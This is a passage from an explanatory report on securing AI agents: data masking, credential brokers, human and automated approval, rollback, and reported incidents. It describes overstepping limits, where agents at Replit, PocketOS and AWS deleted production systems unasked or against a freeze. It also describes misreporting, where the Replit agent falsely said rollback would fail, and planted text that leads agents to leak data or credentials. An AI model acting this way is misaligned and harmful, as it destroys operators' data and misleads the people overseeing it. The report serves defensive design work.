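UiPath and ServiceNow both document reversible masking for agents as well as for simpler AI features. UiPath's *PII masking* (personally identifiable information) also covers files that an agent downloads, but it is off by default. Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, wrote in March 2025 that ServiceNow's customers also had to switch masking on.

The software must first detect sensitive data, which it can do in two ways. It can search for a pattern, such as the three, two and four digits separated by hyphens in a US social security number. According to ServiceNow's *Configure Data Discovery patterns*, an administrator can also require a keyword nearby, which helps to distinguish a date of birth from a hiring date in the same format. Names have no fixed format, so the software needs a name-recognition model, trained to pick out people, organisations and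 places in ordinary sentences. ServiceNow's example is a user who types "Contact John Smith at 123 Main St" into an incident record.

UiPath's detector gives each possible match a confidence score, and the software masks matches that score above a threshold, which is 0.5 unless an administrator changes it. With a higher threshold, the software leaves more harmless text unmasked but also misses more personal data.

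ServiceNow's documentation is inconsistent about its second method, name recognition. *Data Privacy for Now Assist* includes it for customers with an additional licence, but *Exploring Data Privacy for Now Assist*, updated on the same day in March 2026, rules it out. The second page is probably out of date, because ServiceNow had stated the same restriction in July 2025.

Some system has to read the original text to mask it. UiPath uses a Microsoft cloud service for detection and states that the process stores no customer data. ServiceNow's customers must agree to let it transfer data to a central ServiceNow environment for name recognition. Masking with these products keeps personal data from the language model, but a company still has to trust whoever runs the detector.

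The second step is to replace each sensitive value. UiPath turns "Call John Doe at 123-456-7890" into "Call person_1 at phone_1". ServiceNow inserts a code for each value, and an administrator chooses what follows the code. According to Snyder, the choices include a realistic but false email address, a fixed dummy number, or a card number with only its last four digits showing. One option, "No Action", adds the code but leaves the real number in place, so a company should inspect the masked prompts it sends.

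The masking software stores a mapping from each placeholder to its original value. Anyone who obtains the mapping can undo the masking, so the mapping needs at least as much protection as the original text. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a research design for reversible masking, keeps the mapping on the user's device, never shows it to the model and discards it when the session ends.

The masked prompt then goes to the model, which uses the placeholders in its response. The software replaces them with the original values, which ServiceNow does inside the customer's own system. A model may invent a placeholder that stands for nothing. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* (2026), which presents a benchmark for masking tools, counts these inventions separately. If an agent names CUSTOMER_3 when the mapping contains only two customers, the harness should refuse the call,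 since guessing could change the wrong record.

The two products also behave differently under heavy load, which is likely during an outage. UiPath allows each tenant (a customer's separate environment) 200 model requests containing personal data per minute and rejects any more until the limit resets. When ServiceNow's name recognition reaches its limit, ServiceNow continues masking with pattern matching alone. A UiPath agent may therefore stall in the middle of a repair, but for sensitive data this is safer than carrying on and sending customers' names to the model, as a ServiceNow agent may do.

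### One log line from the orders service

In the following invented example, the harness masks one line of the log before the orders agent reads it.

```
original   09:14:07 orders-test ERROR customer 48213 (Maria Okafor,
           maria.okafor@example.com): unsupported address format

masked     09:14:07 orders-test ERROR customer CUSTOMER_1 (PERSON_1,
           EMAIL_1): unsupported address format

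reply      The lookup fails because of CUSTOMER_1's address format.
           query_customers(record_id="CUSTOMER_1",
                           fields="record_id, address_format")

restored   query_customers(record_id="48213",
                           fields="record_id, address_format")
```

The restored call needs only one of the mapping's three pairs, the customer number. The database returns that number with the format "international", and the harness changes 48213 back to CUSTOMER_1 before passing the result to the model. The agent can then propose the configuration change, which contains no personal data and needs no restoration.

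A general-purpose detector would probably miss the customer number, because any five digits could be a port number or an error code. The retailer would need its own pattern for digits that follow the word "customer".

The harness should replace the placeholders in a call with the real values before the policy check runs, so that the check is applied to the actual record the call will affect.

Restoring the real values can also undo the protection. Suppose the planted delivery note leads the agent to email "PERSON_1, EMAIL_1" to an outsider. The model has never seen the real values, but a harness that restores them in every tool call would put them in the message. The harness therefore needs a rule for each destination. For instance, it could restore customer numbers in database queries but leave placeholders in outgoing mail.

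### What must stay consistent across systems

To diagnose a fault, an agent often has to connect a ticket, a log and a database record. It can do this with masked data only if each value always gets the same placeholder and no two values share one. In Snyder's sample ticket, one customer's email address appears in three entries and gets the same placeholder each time.

Some common masking techniques remove differences the agent needs to diagnose a fault. If every customer number becomes 00000, the agent cannot tell whether the fault affects one customer or a thousand. Showing only the last four digits of card numbers still distinguishes some cards, but there are only 10,000 possible endings. Among 120 cards with random endings, the chance that at least two share an ending is about one half.

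All of the agent's tools must also share one mapping for the whole task. Otherwise the same customer could be CUSTOMER_1 in the log and CUSTOMER_4 in the database. The software has to recognise different spellings of a value, such as a phone number with and without spaces. *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs* addresses a similar problem in its leak check, which matches numbers despite different separators and recognises Russian surnames in every grammatical case.

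Relations between values may matter as much as the values themselves. *Veil-Then-Reveal* masks dates by adding a secret shift, Δ. If ν(d) is the number of day d in a calendar of N days, the substitute is day (ν(d) + Δ) mod N, and subtracting Δ restores the original. With a shift of 40 days, an order placed on 3 March and delivered on 10 March appears to have been placed on 12 April and delivered on 19 April, still seven days apart. If the model calculates a return deadline 14 days after the order, it gets 26 April, and subtracting the shift gives the correct date, 17 March. In IT operations, the log and the record of recent software changes would need the same shift, or the agent could not tell which change came just before the fault.

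If a customer's placeholder never changes, anyone who collects masked records could assemble that customer's history and perhaps work out who they are. Using new placeholders for each task avoids this, and keeping them consistent within the task still lets the agent join the records it needs.

### Keeping passwords and keys out of the context

Although an agent sometimes has to refer to a customer, it never has to read a password. A credential broker, a program between the agent and the systems it uses, can hold the password and add it when the agent makes a call. When the orders agent requests a query, the broker adds the database password to the request, and the agent receives only the result.

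Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company adopted this arrangement for its hosted agents. In an earlier design, code written by its model Claude ran in the same container (an isolated software environment) that held the credentials. An attacker only had to plant text that got Claude to read its own environment, and anyone who obtained the credentials could start new, unrestricted sessions. Credentials with narrower permissions would have helped, but Anthropic thought it unwise to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with them.

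The system now keeps credentials from the agent in two ways. For code repositories, it uses the repository's access token to set up the connection before work begins, so the agent can fetch and submit code without handling the token. For other tools, a proxy takes a token that identifies the session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and makes the call, so neither the agent nor the harness receives the credential.

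Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a proxy that intercepts requests as they leave the agent's isolated environment. If a request is going to the company's code server, the proxy adds the secret for that server, which can be different for each agent. The proxy must decrypt an encrypted request before changing it, so it can read all the traffic it handles and needs strong protection itself.

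Designers disagree about whether an agent should be allowed to hold a temporary credential. *CB4A* (2026), a draft specification for credential brokers, gives the agent short-lived, narrow substitutes for the real keys. agentgateway (2026), whose software is a proxy that can add the secret to the agent's requests, replies that a temporary credential is still a reusable secret inside a system that is not fully trusted: "Shrinking the window isn’t the same as closing it." Adding the secret at the proxy is the stronger design where all the agent's traffic passes through the proxy, and short-lived credentials are a reasonable fallback elsewhere.

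A broker protects only the secrets it holds. It does not protect an administrator's password that someone has left in a file, like the one the orders agent found in the earlier example. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) warns that an agent with a command line can search configuration files, keys and logs for secrets, then upload them or hide them in a public comment. GitHub's system hides the contents of selected folders from the agent by covering them with empty folders. It also holds back everything the agent tries to publish until the agent has finished, and removes any secrets it finds.

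### What masking does not prevent

Masking keeps data secret, but neither masking nor a credential broker stops an agent from making a harmful change. If an agent tries to delete a customer table, the broker will attach a valid password to the call unless another control blocks it. GitHub acknowledges that an agent without access to secrets can still flood a project with pointless requests or post objectionable links, so it also limits the kinds and number of changes an agent may make.

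Reversible masking does not solve the confused deputy problem either. ServiceNow shows users the real values in the response because its masking is meant to keep data from the model, not from the person asking. In the earlier example of the contractor, the model would receive placeholders, but the contractor would still see the customers' names. Snyder therefore presents masking as a complement to role-based access.

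Masking a prompt also leaves the stored data unchanged, so another program or someone with a stolen password can still reach every name in the database. Snyder directs customers who want to mask data inside their ServiceNow system to a separate product.

A masked prompt can still identify someone. In one of Snyder's examples, an employee is 41, works remotely from Chicago and plans to return from parental leave after 12 weeks. Even without the name, email address and phone number, a colleague could probably guess who it is. Detectors also miss some values, and masking can remove details an agent needs. Salesforce turned masking off for agents but kept it for features such as suggested service replies.

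### What the joint guidance asks for instead

In their joint guidance of May 2026, ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents gather prompts, company documents and keys in one place, which makes them attractive targets, and that a compromised agent could use its tools to smuggle data out. They recommend "sanitisation" of agents' inputs as a defence against malicious instructions, but they do not recommend masking, redaction or placeholders.

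The agencies mainly recommend keeping sensitive data away from agents altogether. For data that an agent handles, they ask for data loss prevention tuned to the way agents behave. Data loss prevention software looks for sensitive information leaving a system and blocks or reports it. It can catch a value that masking missed, but only after the agent has read the data, and only if the software recognises the value in the form the agent sends it. For secrets, the agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete, but they do not ask companies to hide those credentials from the agent.

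The agencies also recommend that companies record agents' prompts, tool calls, memory and internal reasoning, which makes masking more useful because these records would put customer data into yet another store. A company that follows this advice would benefit from masking the records as it writes them. The agencies do not say whether a task on customer records becomes non-sensitive once the agent sees only placeholders. With placeholders, the orders agent's query would reveal very little, but the credential behind it could still open every customer's record.

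## The case for approval before high-risk actions

An agent with narrow permissions and masked data can still choose the wrong action. Azure SRE Agent, a Microsoft product that diagnoses and repairs cloud services, once switched off a virtual machine after completing only three of the five safety checks in its instructions. In *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*, Sanchit Mehta of Microsoft (2026) says the agent had the right authority but took the wrong action. Requiring approval means someone else decides whether such an action goes ahead, at a point when stopping it causes only a delay.

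The argument for approval is strongest for actions that nobody can reverse. If the orders agent restarts the wrong service, customers may lose access for a minute. If it deletes a table that has no backup, a reviewer who reads the log the next morning cannot restore it. Mehta wants to make many more actions safe enough to run without approval, yet still calls human review the right boundary for irreversible actions with serious consequences. A person may also know things that no system records, such as that the retailer's biggest sale of the year starts in an hour.

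### What the joint guidance asks for

ASD's ACSC and its partners say that system designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. In one of their examples, an agent with the goal of maximising uptime might disable security updates because they cause reboots. This change serves the agent's goal, so the agent would have little reason to flag it as risky.

The agencies ask companies to classify an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility. They say system resets, network egress (sending data out of the company's network) and deletion of critical records should wait for a person's approval. Any request to delete logs or audit records should stay in quarantine until someone reviews it. This rule would have stopped the patching agent from wiping the firewall logs. An agent in an uncertain situation should stop and escalate.

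The guidance does not specify how to combine the three factors or where to set the thresholds. The table below shows one way to sort the orders agent's possible actions, including some that its current ticket forbids but another might allow.

| Tier | Actions | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Runs alone | Read the test logs; query up to 20 address formats | Changes nothing and reveals little |
| Runs alone, with an alert to the engineer | Restart the test copy | Easy to repeat, and no customer notices |
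| Waits for one person | Edit the test configuration file; restart production | Production may load the file; a restart interrupts orders |
| Waits for two people | Change a production setting; send customer data outside the company | Affects every customer, or nobody can undo it |
| Refused | Delete the customer table or any log; change the agent's own permissions | The ticket can never require it |

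The same command appears in two tiers because its risk depends more on its target than on its name. Reading data can also be risky, so a query for 50,000 full customer records belongs with the actions that require approval or are blocked.

### What the reviewer should see

A reviewer can judge an action only from what the approval request contains. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, because a reviewer learns very little from the name of a familiar service. Mehta also recommends showing the evidence behind the action. Without it, a reviewer cannot distinguish a reasonable restart of a server that has stopped responding from a reckless one proposed by an agent that never managed to check the server.

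Microsoft's *Run modes*, part of the documentation for Azure SRE Agent, gives a sample approval request. The agent reports that a named production service is slow because of high memory use, proposes a restart, and warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime. The reviewer can then click Approve or Deny. The request includes the target, the effect and the reason, but the reason is the agent's own account. If the agent has misread the memory figures, the request presents that mistake to the reviewer as fact.

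The harness can reduce this problem by building the request from the actual tool call and attaching the evidence itself. For the orders agent's configuration change, it might show this:

```
action      edit_config on orders-test.yaml
change      address_format: "national" -> "international"
used by     orders-test; production not yet ruled out
evidence    log line 09:14:07; database result for CUSTOMER_1
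if wrong    the service may reject addresses after its next restart
undo        restore the previous version of the file and restart
asked by    the engineer who filed the ticket
valid for   15 minutes
```

The line about production is the most useful one here because it shows the engineer what to check before answering. The time limit matters because the system may change while the request is pending.

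### Approving a plan or each command

Approving every command gives the reviewer the most control, but an agent can issue hundreds during a single incident. Mehta objects that a person who approves each one is still operating the system "one click at a time". Approving only a plan takes far less time, but the agent can change its plan between any two commands, and later commands run unchecked if nothing ties them to the approved plan.

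One compromise is to divide the plan into stages. The *Document history* for AWS DevOps Agent, a repair agent sold by Amazon Web Services (AWS), lists instructions added in December 2026 for running a repair plan one stage at a time. The document now calls the product AWS Ops Agent. An operator can stop the plan partway or roll back its changes. Staging suits repairs in which the result of one stage determines whether the next still makes sense.

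Another approach is to have the agent write the change without making it. In a workflow described on AWS's developer blog, a coding agent edits the files that define the cloud system and submits the edits as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer can review line by line. After the review, the company's usual deployment software carries out the change. The reviewer sees exactly what will run, and the agent never needs permission to deploy it. This method is slower than a direct command, so it suits lasting configuration changes better than an urgent restart.

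### Two people, and borrowed rights

Approval by the person who gave the agent its task is only a partial check, because a malicious insider would approve their own request. Two-person sign-off requires someone else to agree. For Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's *User roles* distinguishes people who can request actions from people who can approve them, and only administrators can approve. In a worked example in Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*, the agent drafts a repair but cannot carry it out, so it waits for approval from a manager who is an administrator. A company that wants two people involved every time also needs a rule against administrators approving repairs they requested.

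ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action, and a human to approve as well before a high-stakes one. The human's approval is the more important safeguard, because agreement among agents is weaker evidence than it looks if they all run on the same model and read the same planted text.

Approval can also control temporary permissions, which the agent gets only after someone approves a specific action. When Azure SRE Agent lacks a permission, it can ask to act temporarily with a user's rights, and only administrators can grant the request. Giving an agent an administrator's rights risks the confused deputy problem unless the grant is very narrow. Mehta describes credentials that work for one tool call, one destination and one operation, and expire after a single use.

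AWS DevOps Agent similarly limits temporary access to the approved action. Takayama (2026) tested the feature and quoted AWS's documentation for it in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*. The customer gives the agent a role that sets the upper limit on its permissions. When an operator approves an action, AWS issues temporary credentials with a session policy covering only the approved operation and resource. The agent can perform only actions that both the role and the session policy permit. The session policy can never include actions outside AWS's list of supported actions.

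Takayama's test shows why the second limit matters. AWS's ready-made role permits almost everything except managing identities and credentials. Takayama first broke a database connection by deleting a firewall rule. The agent diagnosed the fault and proposed restoring the rule, which the role permitted, but it could not do so because the repair was not on AWS's list. In another trial, the fault was a missing network route, and adding a route was on the list. After Takayama pressed Approve, the agent added the route and restored the application.

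### Operating modes in Azure and AWS

Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* presents the modes of Azure SRE Agent in order of increasing trust. In ReadOnly mode, the agent only monitors. In Review mode, it investigates, proposes an action and waits for approval. In Autonomous mode, it acts immediately and reports afterwards. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, and Autonomous for test environments, daily health checks and cost reports. It advises customers to start in Review for two to four weeks, then switch the patterns they always approve to Autonomous.

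| | Azure SRE Agent | AWS DevOps Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Runs alone | Available by default |
| Changes | Wait in Review mode, run at once in Autonomous mode | Off by default; once enabled, each one waits for approval |
| Deletions | Blocked in production, according to Mehta | Refused even if an operator approves |
| Approver | An administrator | An operator, whose name goes into the audit log |

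A new Azure agent starts in Review mode, but the mode on an individual incident plan or scheduled task overrides that setting, and both default to Autonomous. A company that saw "Review" on the settings page could therefore have incident plans that change systems without approval. Mehta describes a stricter arrangement in which every production change waits for a person. Customers who want that should set the mode on each plan.

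Review mode is also limited to operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send an email, post to a chat channel or query an outside service without approval, unless the customer adds further controls. These actions are forms of network egress, for which ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend human approval.

AWS took a more cautious approach. According to AWS's *What's new*, the agent has been able to make changes on request since 25 August 2026, but only if customers switch this on. The agent will not delete anything, even when the customer's role permits deletion. Takayama reports that AWS's documentation says operators should delete resources themselves with their own credentials. The agent also will not alter the permission boundaries that constrain it.

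An approval requirement, like an access limit, applies only to the channels where it is enforced. Mehta reports that Microsoft found and closed a gap that let an agent reach a blocked action through a different channel.

### How tested rollback changes what needs approval

A company can partly control how reversible a change is. For example, a configuration edit is easy to reverse if the system saves each version and can restore it in seconds. AWS's *Recover from failed changes*, an older guide to running cloud systems, says nobody should approve a change without considering what happens if it fails. It recommends an automated rollback plan and, for changes that can't be reversed, a documented recovery process and explicit acceptance of the risk. AWS's DevOps Agent generates repair plans that include steps to check whether a repair worked and to revert it if it did not.

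A simple calculation shows how rollback affects the need for approval. Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, H the harm if it is, and r the share of that harm that rollback prevents. The expected loss is p × H × (1 − r). If a reviewer catches a share q of wrong actions and each review costs c in time and delay, approval pays for itself when

q × p × H × (1 − r) > c.

Suppose 2% of production configuration edits are wrong, a bad one costs $50,000, a reviewer catches half of them, and each review costs $20. Without rollback, a review saves $500 on average, far more than it costs. If rollback prevents 99% of the harm, a review saves only $5, which is less than its $20 cost. These figures are invented, and the harm from rare disasters is very hard to estimate, so a company should be reluctant to drop approval wherever the worst case is ruinous.

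STRATUS, a research system that Chen and colleagues presented in 2025, uses several agents to keep cloud services reliable and builds rollback into their repairs. It follows a rule called transactional no-regression, under which a failed repair should leave the service no worse than before, as measured, for example, by the share of requests that fail. The term "transactional" comes from databases, where a transaction is a group of changes that either all take effect or are all undone.

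Under such a rule, the orders agent would save the old configuration, make its edit, restart the service and compare error rates. If errors rose, it would restore the old configuration and restart again before trying anything else. A reviewer would then have less reason to inspect each attempt and could focus on whether the rollback works and whether the error rate reflects the harms that matter. For example, an edit that lowered the error rate by silently discarding orders would pass the check. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a survey that recommends such rollback for agents, notes that the evidence for these practices comes mainly from software repositories and test systems.

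Rollback also requires knowing what happened. *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from faults, gives the example of a payment service that completes a charge but whose reply never reaches the agent. The agent sees a timeout and cannot tell whether the customer has paid. If it tries again, it may charge the customer twice. The benchmark has 36 workflows and 36 fault scenarios across eight business areas, and it scores recovery separately from task skill because an agent that does the task well may still recover poorly from a fault.

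A company can relax approval requirements for changes it has practiced reversing, provided the agent cannot alter the backup. Actions that could send emails, disclose records or lose orders still need approval, because restoring a file cannot undo those effects.

### The case for an automated reviewer

Human reviewers are slow and get tired. Anthropic describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests stop paying close attention. During an outage at night, the reviewer may be asleep, or may approve anything that seems likely to end it. An automated reviewer checks the thousandth call as thoroughly as the first and adds little delay. It can also read a long script in full, whereas a hurried engineer would read only the first few lines.

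A company that relies on people for approval has to limit it to a few actions, so it must predict which actions are dangerous. With an automated reviewer, it can check nearly every command and send only the doubtful ones to a person. Mistakes in predicting which actions are dangerous then matter less, as long as firm limits apply to the worst actions.

Microsoft is building a reviewer like this for Azure SRE Agent. It would operate outside the agent's reasoning and score each proposed action on the operation, the target and the quality of the evidence. Low-risk actions with current evidence would proceed, while actions with critical targets or weak evidence would go to a person. Mehta calls this the least settled part of the design.

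AWS proposes to replace some human review with mathematical proof. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) describes AWS Greenlight, a service released in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers write rules for their agents, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will follow them. This avoids the wait for human approval, which many businesses complain takes too long. However, as with Progent's solver, proving that an agent obeys a rule does not show that the rule is right, and human approval remains most useful for actions where nobody has managed to write a suitable rule.

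### How Anthropic's auto mode works

Claude Code's auto mode is the best-documented automated reviewer. Anthropic's description covers the version that used its Sonnet 4.6 model as the reviewer. Anthropic has since made auto mode the default.

Most actions never reach the reviewer. Claude Code automatically allows tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and actions permitted by narrow rules the user has set. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because developers can inspect and reverse them through version control. The reviewer checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests, outside tools and the creation of sub-agents. When auto mode starts, Claude Code suspends broad permissions such as unrestricted shell access, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

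The reviewer first applies a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the same model checks it again using step-by-step reasoning, which clears most false alarms. The reviewer evaluates what an action would do, so if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer checks the script's contents.

The automated reviewer sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot persuade the reviewer to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions. If the orders agent reads the hostile delivery note and tries to send out the customer table, the reviewer doesn't see the note. It sees an engineer asking for a repair and an agent sending data to a stranger. A human reviewer who reads the agent's explanation lacks this protection. However, the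 automated reviewer cannot tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

A separate scanner checks tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. When an agent hands work to a sub-agent, the reviewer checks the assignment beforehand and everything the sub-agent did afterwards.

More than twenty default rules tell the reviewer what to block, in four groups:

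- destroying data or sending it outside, such as mass deletion of cloud storage
- weakening security, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions
- trusting things without reason, such as searching for usable credentials or running code from outside sources
- skipping review or affecting other people, such as deploying to production or changing shared resources

Companies can edit these rules and add exceptions, and a clear request from the user can authorise an action that a rule would otherwise block. The reviewer interprets such requests narrowly. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction.

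When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells the agent why and instructs it to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it stops the agent and hands control to the user. If no user is present, the process ends. The agent can therefore usually recover from a false alarm with one retry, but it can't keep trying for a forbidden result for long before the user takes over or the process ends.

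Auto mode's assumptions suit programming better than IT operations. If the orders service's configuration file is in the project folder, the agent can edit it without any check, because auto mode assumes someone can reverse the edit later. This works for source code awaiting review, but a live service may load the new setting within seconds. A company using auto mode for operations would need its own rule for such files. Auto mode missed 17% of the dangerous actions in one small test, and Anthropic warns that it does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

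OpenAI treats model reviewers only as advisory checks that can flag ambiguity and recommend escalation. It says they should never be the only protection against effects that must not happen automatically. It calls for an enforced policy for such effects, such as a payment limit or a blocked destination.

### Low-risk tasks only, or wider autonomy

ASD's ACSC and its partners would limit agents to low-risk tasks, but their guidance also describes human approval for high-stakes actions. Such approval seems unnecessary if agents never attempt those actions. The two recommendations are consistent if approval applies when an agent assigned a low-risk task attempts something riskier, and the agencies do ask for mechanisms that stop such agents from moving into riskier work by themselves. However, they also recommend gradually increasing agents' access and autonomy through phased deployment, without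 saying whether later phases may include higher-risk tasks.

OpenAI wants companies to give agents increasingly ambitious work under enforced limits. It would treat production changes, movements of sensitive data and significant financial actions as boundaries, each with a limit, a required approval and a recovery path. When an agent needs to cross one, the company should grant temporary access and reassess the task. OpenAI also argues that people turn to less governed tools when controls make legitimate work difficult, so a strict ban may leave a company less safe than a supervised agent would.

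Anthropic designed auto mode for users who would otherwise turn off permission requests altogether, and for tasks where manual approval adds little safety for the effort it takes. Auto mode is a large improvement over no checks, but Anthropic concedes that it is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

Both companies sell agents and gain from wider use, though that does not make their arguments wrong. The main disagreement is over whether companies can yet get evidence that an agent's limits work. OpenAI would expand an agent's reach as a company gathers this evidence. The agencies doubt that companies can get it yet, because current security tests for agents are sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly capture real conditions. They warn that gaps in these tests can make reliable validation "nearly impossible".

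Both sides would require human approval for the most dangerous actions, such as a deletion in production or a transfer of customer data. They differ more over ordinary production work, such as a restart that an experienced engineer would approve without much thought and that a tested rollback could repair. Under OpenAI's approach, the orders agent could do that work with approval, and perhaps later without it. On a strict reading of the agencies' advice, the agent would stay in the test environment, preferably with a masked copy of the database.

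## Whether tighter access would have prevented the recorded incidents

In three widely reported accidents between July 2025 and April 2026, an AI agent with valid credentials damaged a live system, and no attacker took part. In all three, the people responsible thought the agent's access was narrower than it was.

### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a platform where customers build software by telling an agent what they want. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build an app. After nine days of work, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr.

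Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, but it existed only as an instruction. SaaStr reports giving the agent eleven warnings in capital letters, and says Replit's design made a true freeze impossible to enforce. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had panicked at empty query results and run commands without permission. A model generates such an explanation after the event, so it is poor evidence of why the agent acted.

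The app used a single database for testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent's development sessions therefore connected directly to the production database, and the agent did not have to search for a credential. Any permission to change test tables also allowed it to delete real ones.

The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data anyway. The Stack dismissed the affair as largely a social media storm and criticised Lemkin for believing the agent. Lemkin told Fortune that with more experience he would have challenged the agent's claim. A company should know how to restore its data without relying on the agent.

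Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised a refund and a postmortem, according to NDTV. That weekend Replit began giving apps separate development and production databases. Replit now connects the agent's sessions to the development database and, for most apps, lets the agent read production data only through a read-only copy. This separation would have stopped the deletion. It does not freeze an app's code, and SaaStr doubted that Replit's new planning-only mode would freeze it either. Replit's *Data recovery* explains how customers can restore a production database to an earlier point, with seven days of history on the Core plan.

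### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which shows AWS customers their spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times first reported the outage in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, and said it lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's summary of that report, *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The published accounts give no further detail about what the engineers asked for.

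Kiro acted with its operator's permissions. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role and told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". The newspaper reported that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them. It also reported that the engineers did not need a second person's approval, which AWS would normally require. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026) also says that Kiro's changes usually need sign-off from two people. None of these accounts mentions a safety instruction to the agent. The unenforced rule was the requirement for a second person's approval, which the operator's permissions were enough to bypass.

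Nobody has reported lost data. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about the interruption and its computing, storage and database services kept running. AWS has since made peer review mandatory for production access and introduced staff training. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro deleted a production environment, so the claim relies on anonymous sources.

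### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and kept its data with the cloud host Railway. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page dates the accident to 24 April 2026. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gave a detailed account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

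The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test copy of the system, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It looked for a token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent Railway a single request to delete the storage volume that held the production database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. Railway deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not realise that it could also delete data.

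The safety rules that Crane cites were all instructions to the agent. One barred it from running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git manages versions of code, so the rule, read literally, did not cover a request to a cloud host. PocketOS had also written its own rules for the project. Crane concludes that such text is only advisory, and that the token system and the host's interface must enforce the limits.

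The deletion also took the backups that Railway stored on the same volume, and the newest copy PocketOS could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old copy and began rebuilding the rest from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data. Railway eventually recovered it, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* quotes Crane's announcement of 27 April.

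In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains that the company keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The deletion had carried over to the backup entries, so the backups looked unavailable in Railway's interface. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website already had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but deletions requested through the API, the interface for programs, took effect immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to API deletions and to the deletion of backups.

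Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been limited. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to narrow a token, so every token gave full control. Abdelwahab replied that a token could be limited to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. Both have a point, because the limits Abdelwahab lists restrict where a token works, while Crane also wanted limits on what it can do. If PocketOS needed the token to manage its live domains, a token restricted to the production environment might still have been able to delete the production volume, whereas a token that could only change domains could not have.

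### User error or agent error

Amazon says that a person made a mistake with access controls and that the AI tool's involvement was a coincidence. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", and described the outages as "small but entirely foreseeable". The employee included a second outage, linked to another tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first said that this outage had not affected a customer-facing AWS service, then called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

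Amazon and the employee can both be right about the December outage, because several things had to go wrong together. Let d mean that the agent attempts a destructive change, a that its permissions allow the change, and n that nobody stops it. Then

P(outage) = P(d) × P(a | d) × P(n | d, a).

Amazon's explanation concerns the second factor, and the employee's concerns the third. If either had been zero, Cost Explorer would have stayed up.

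Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. That is true, since a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But Amazon leaves out the first factor, how often whoever holds the role tries something so drastic. The Verge's reporter doubts that an engineer would deliberately scrap and rebuild a system to make a change, except in dire circumstances. An overly broad role may do no harm for years if only cautious engineers hold it. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

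Amazon has an interest in the answer because it sells Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership had set a goal of 80% weekly use of the tool. The employees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot check what they saw. Still, Amazon's remedy supports part of the employees' case. Correcting the misconfigured role would have been enough if it had been the only problem, but AWS also made peer review mandatory.

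The dispute resumed in March 2026 after outages on Amazon's shopping site. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and that someone removed the reference to AI before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon replied that only one of the outages involved an AI tool. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Tighter limits on the tool's access to production would not have prevented that outage, because the engineer acted on the advice.

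### What each safeguard would have done

The table below assumes that each company had set up the safeguard and enforced it outside the model. The first row covers roles defined by job, such as "developer", and the second covers permissions limited to the task.

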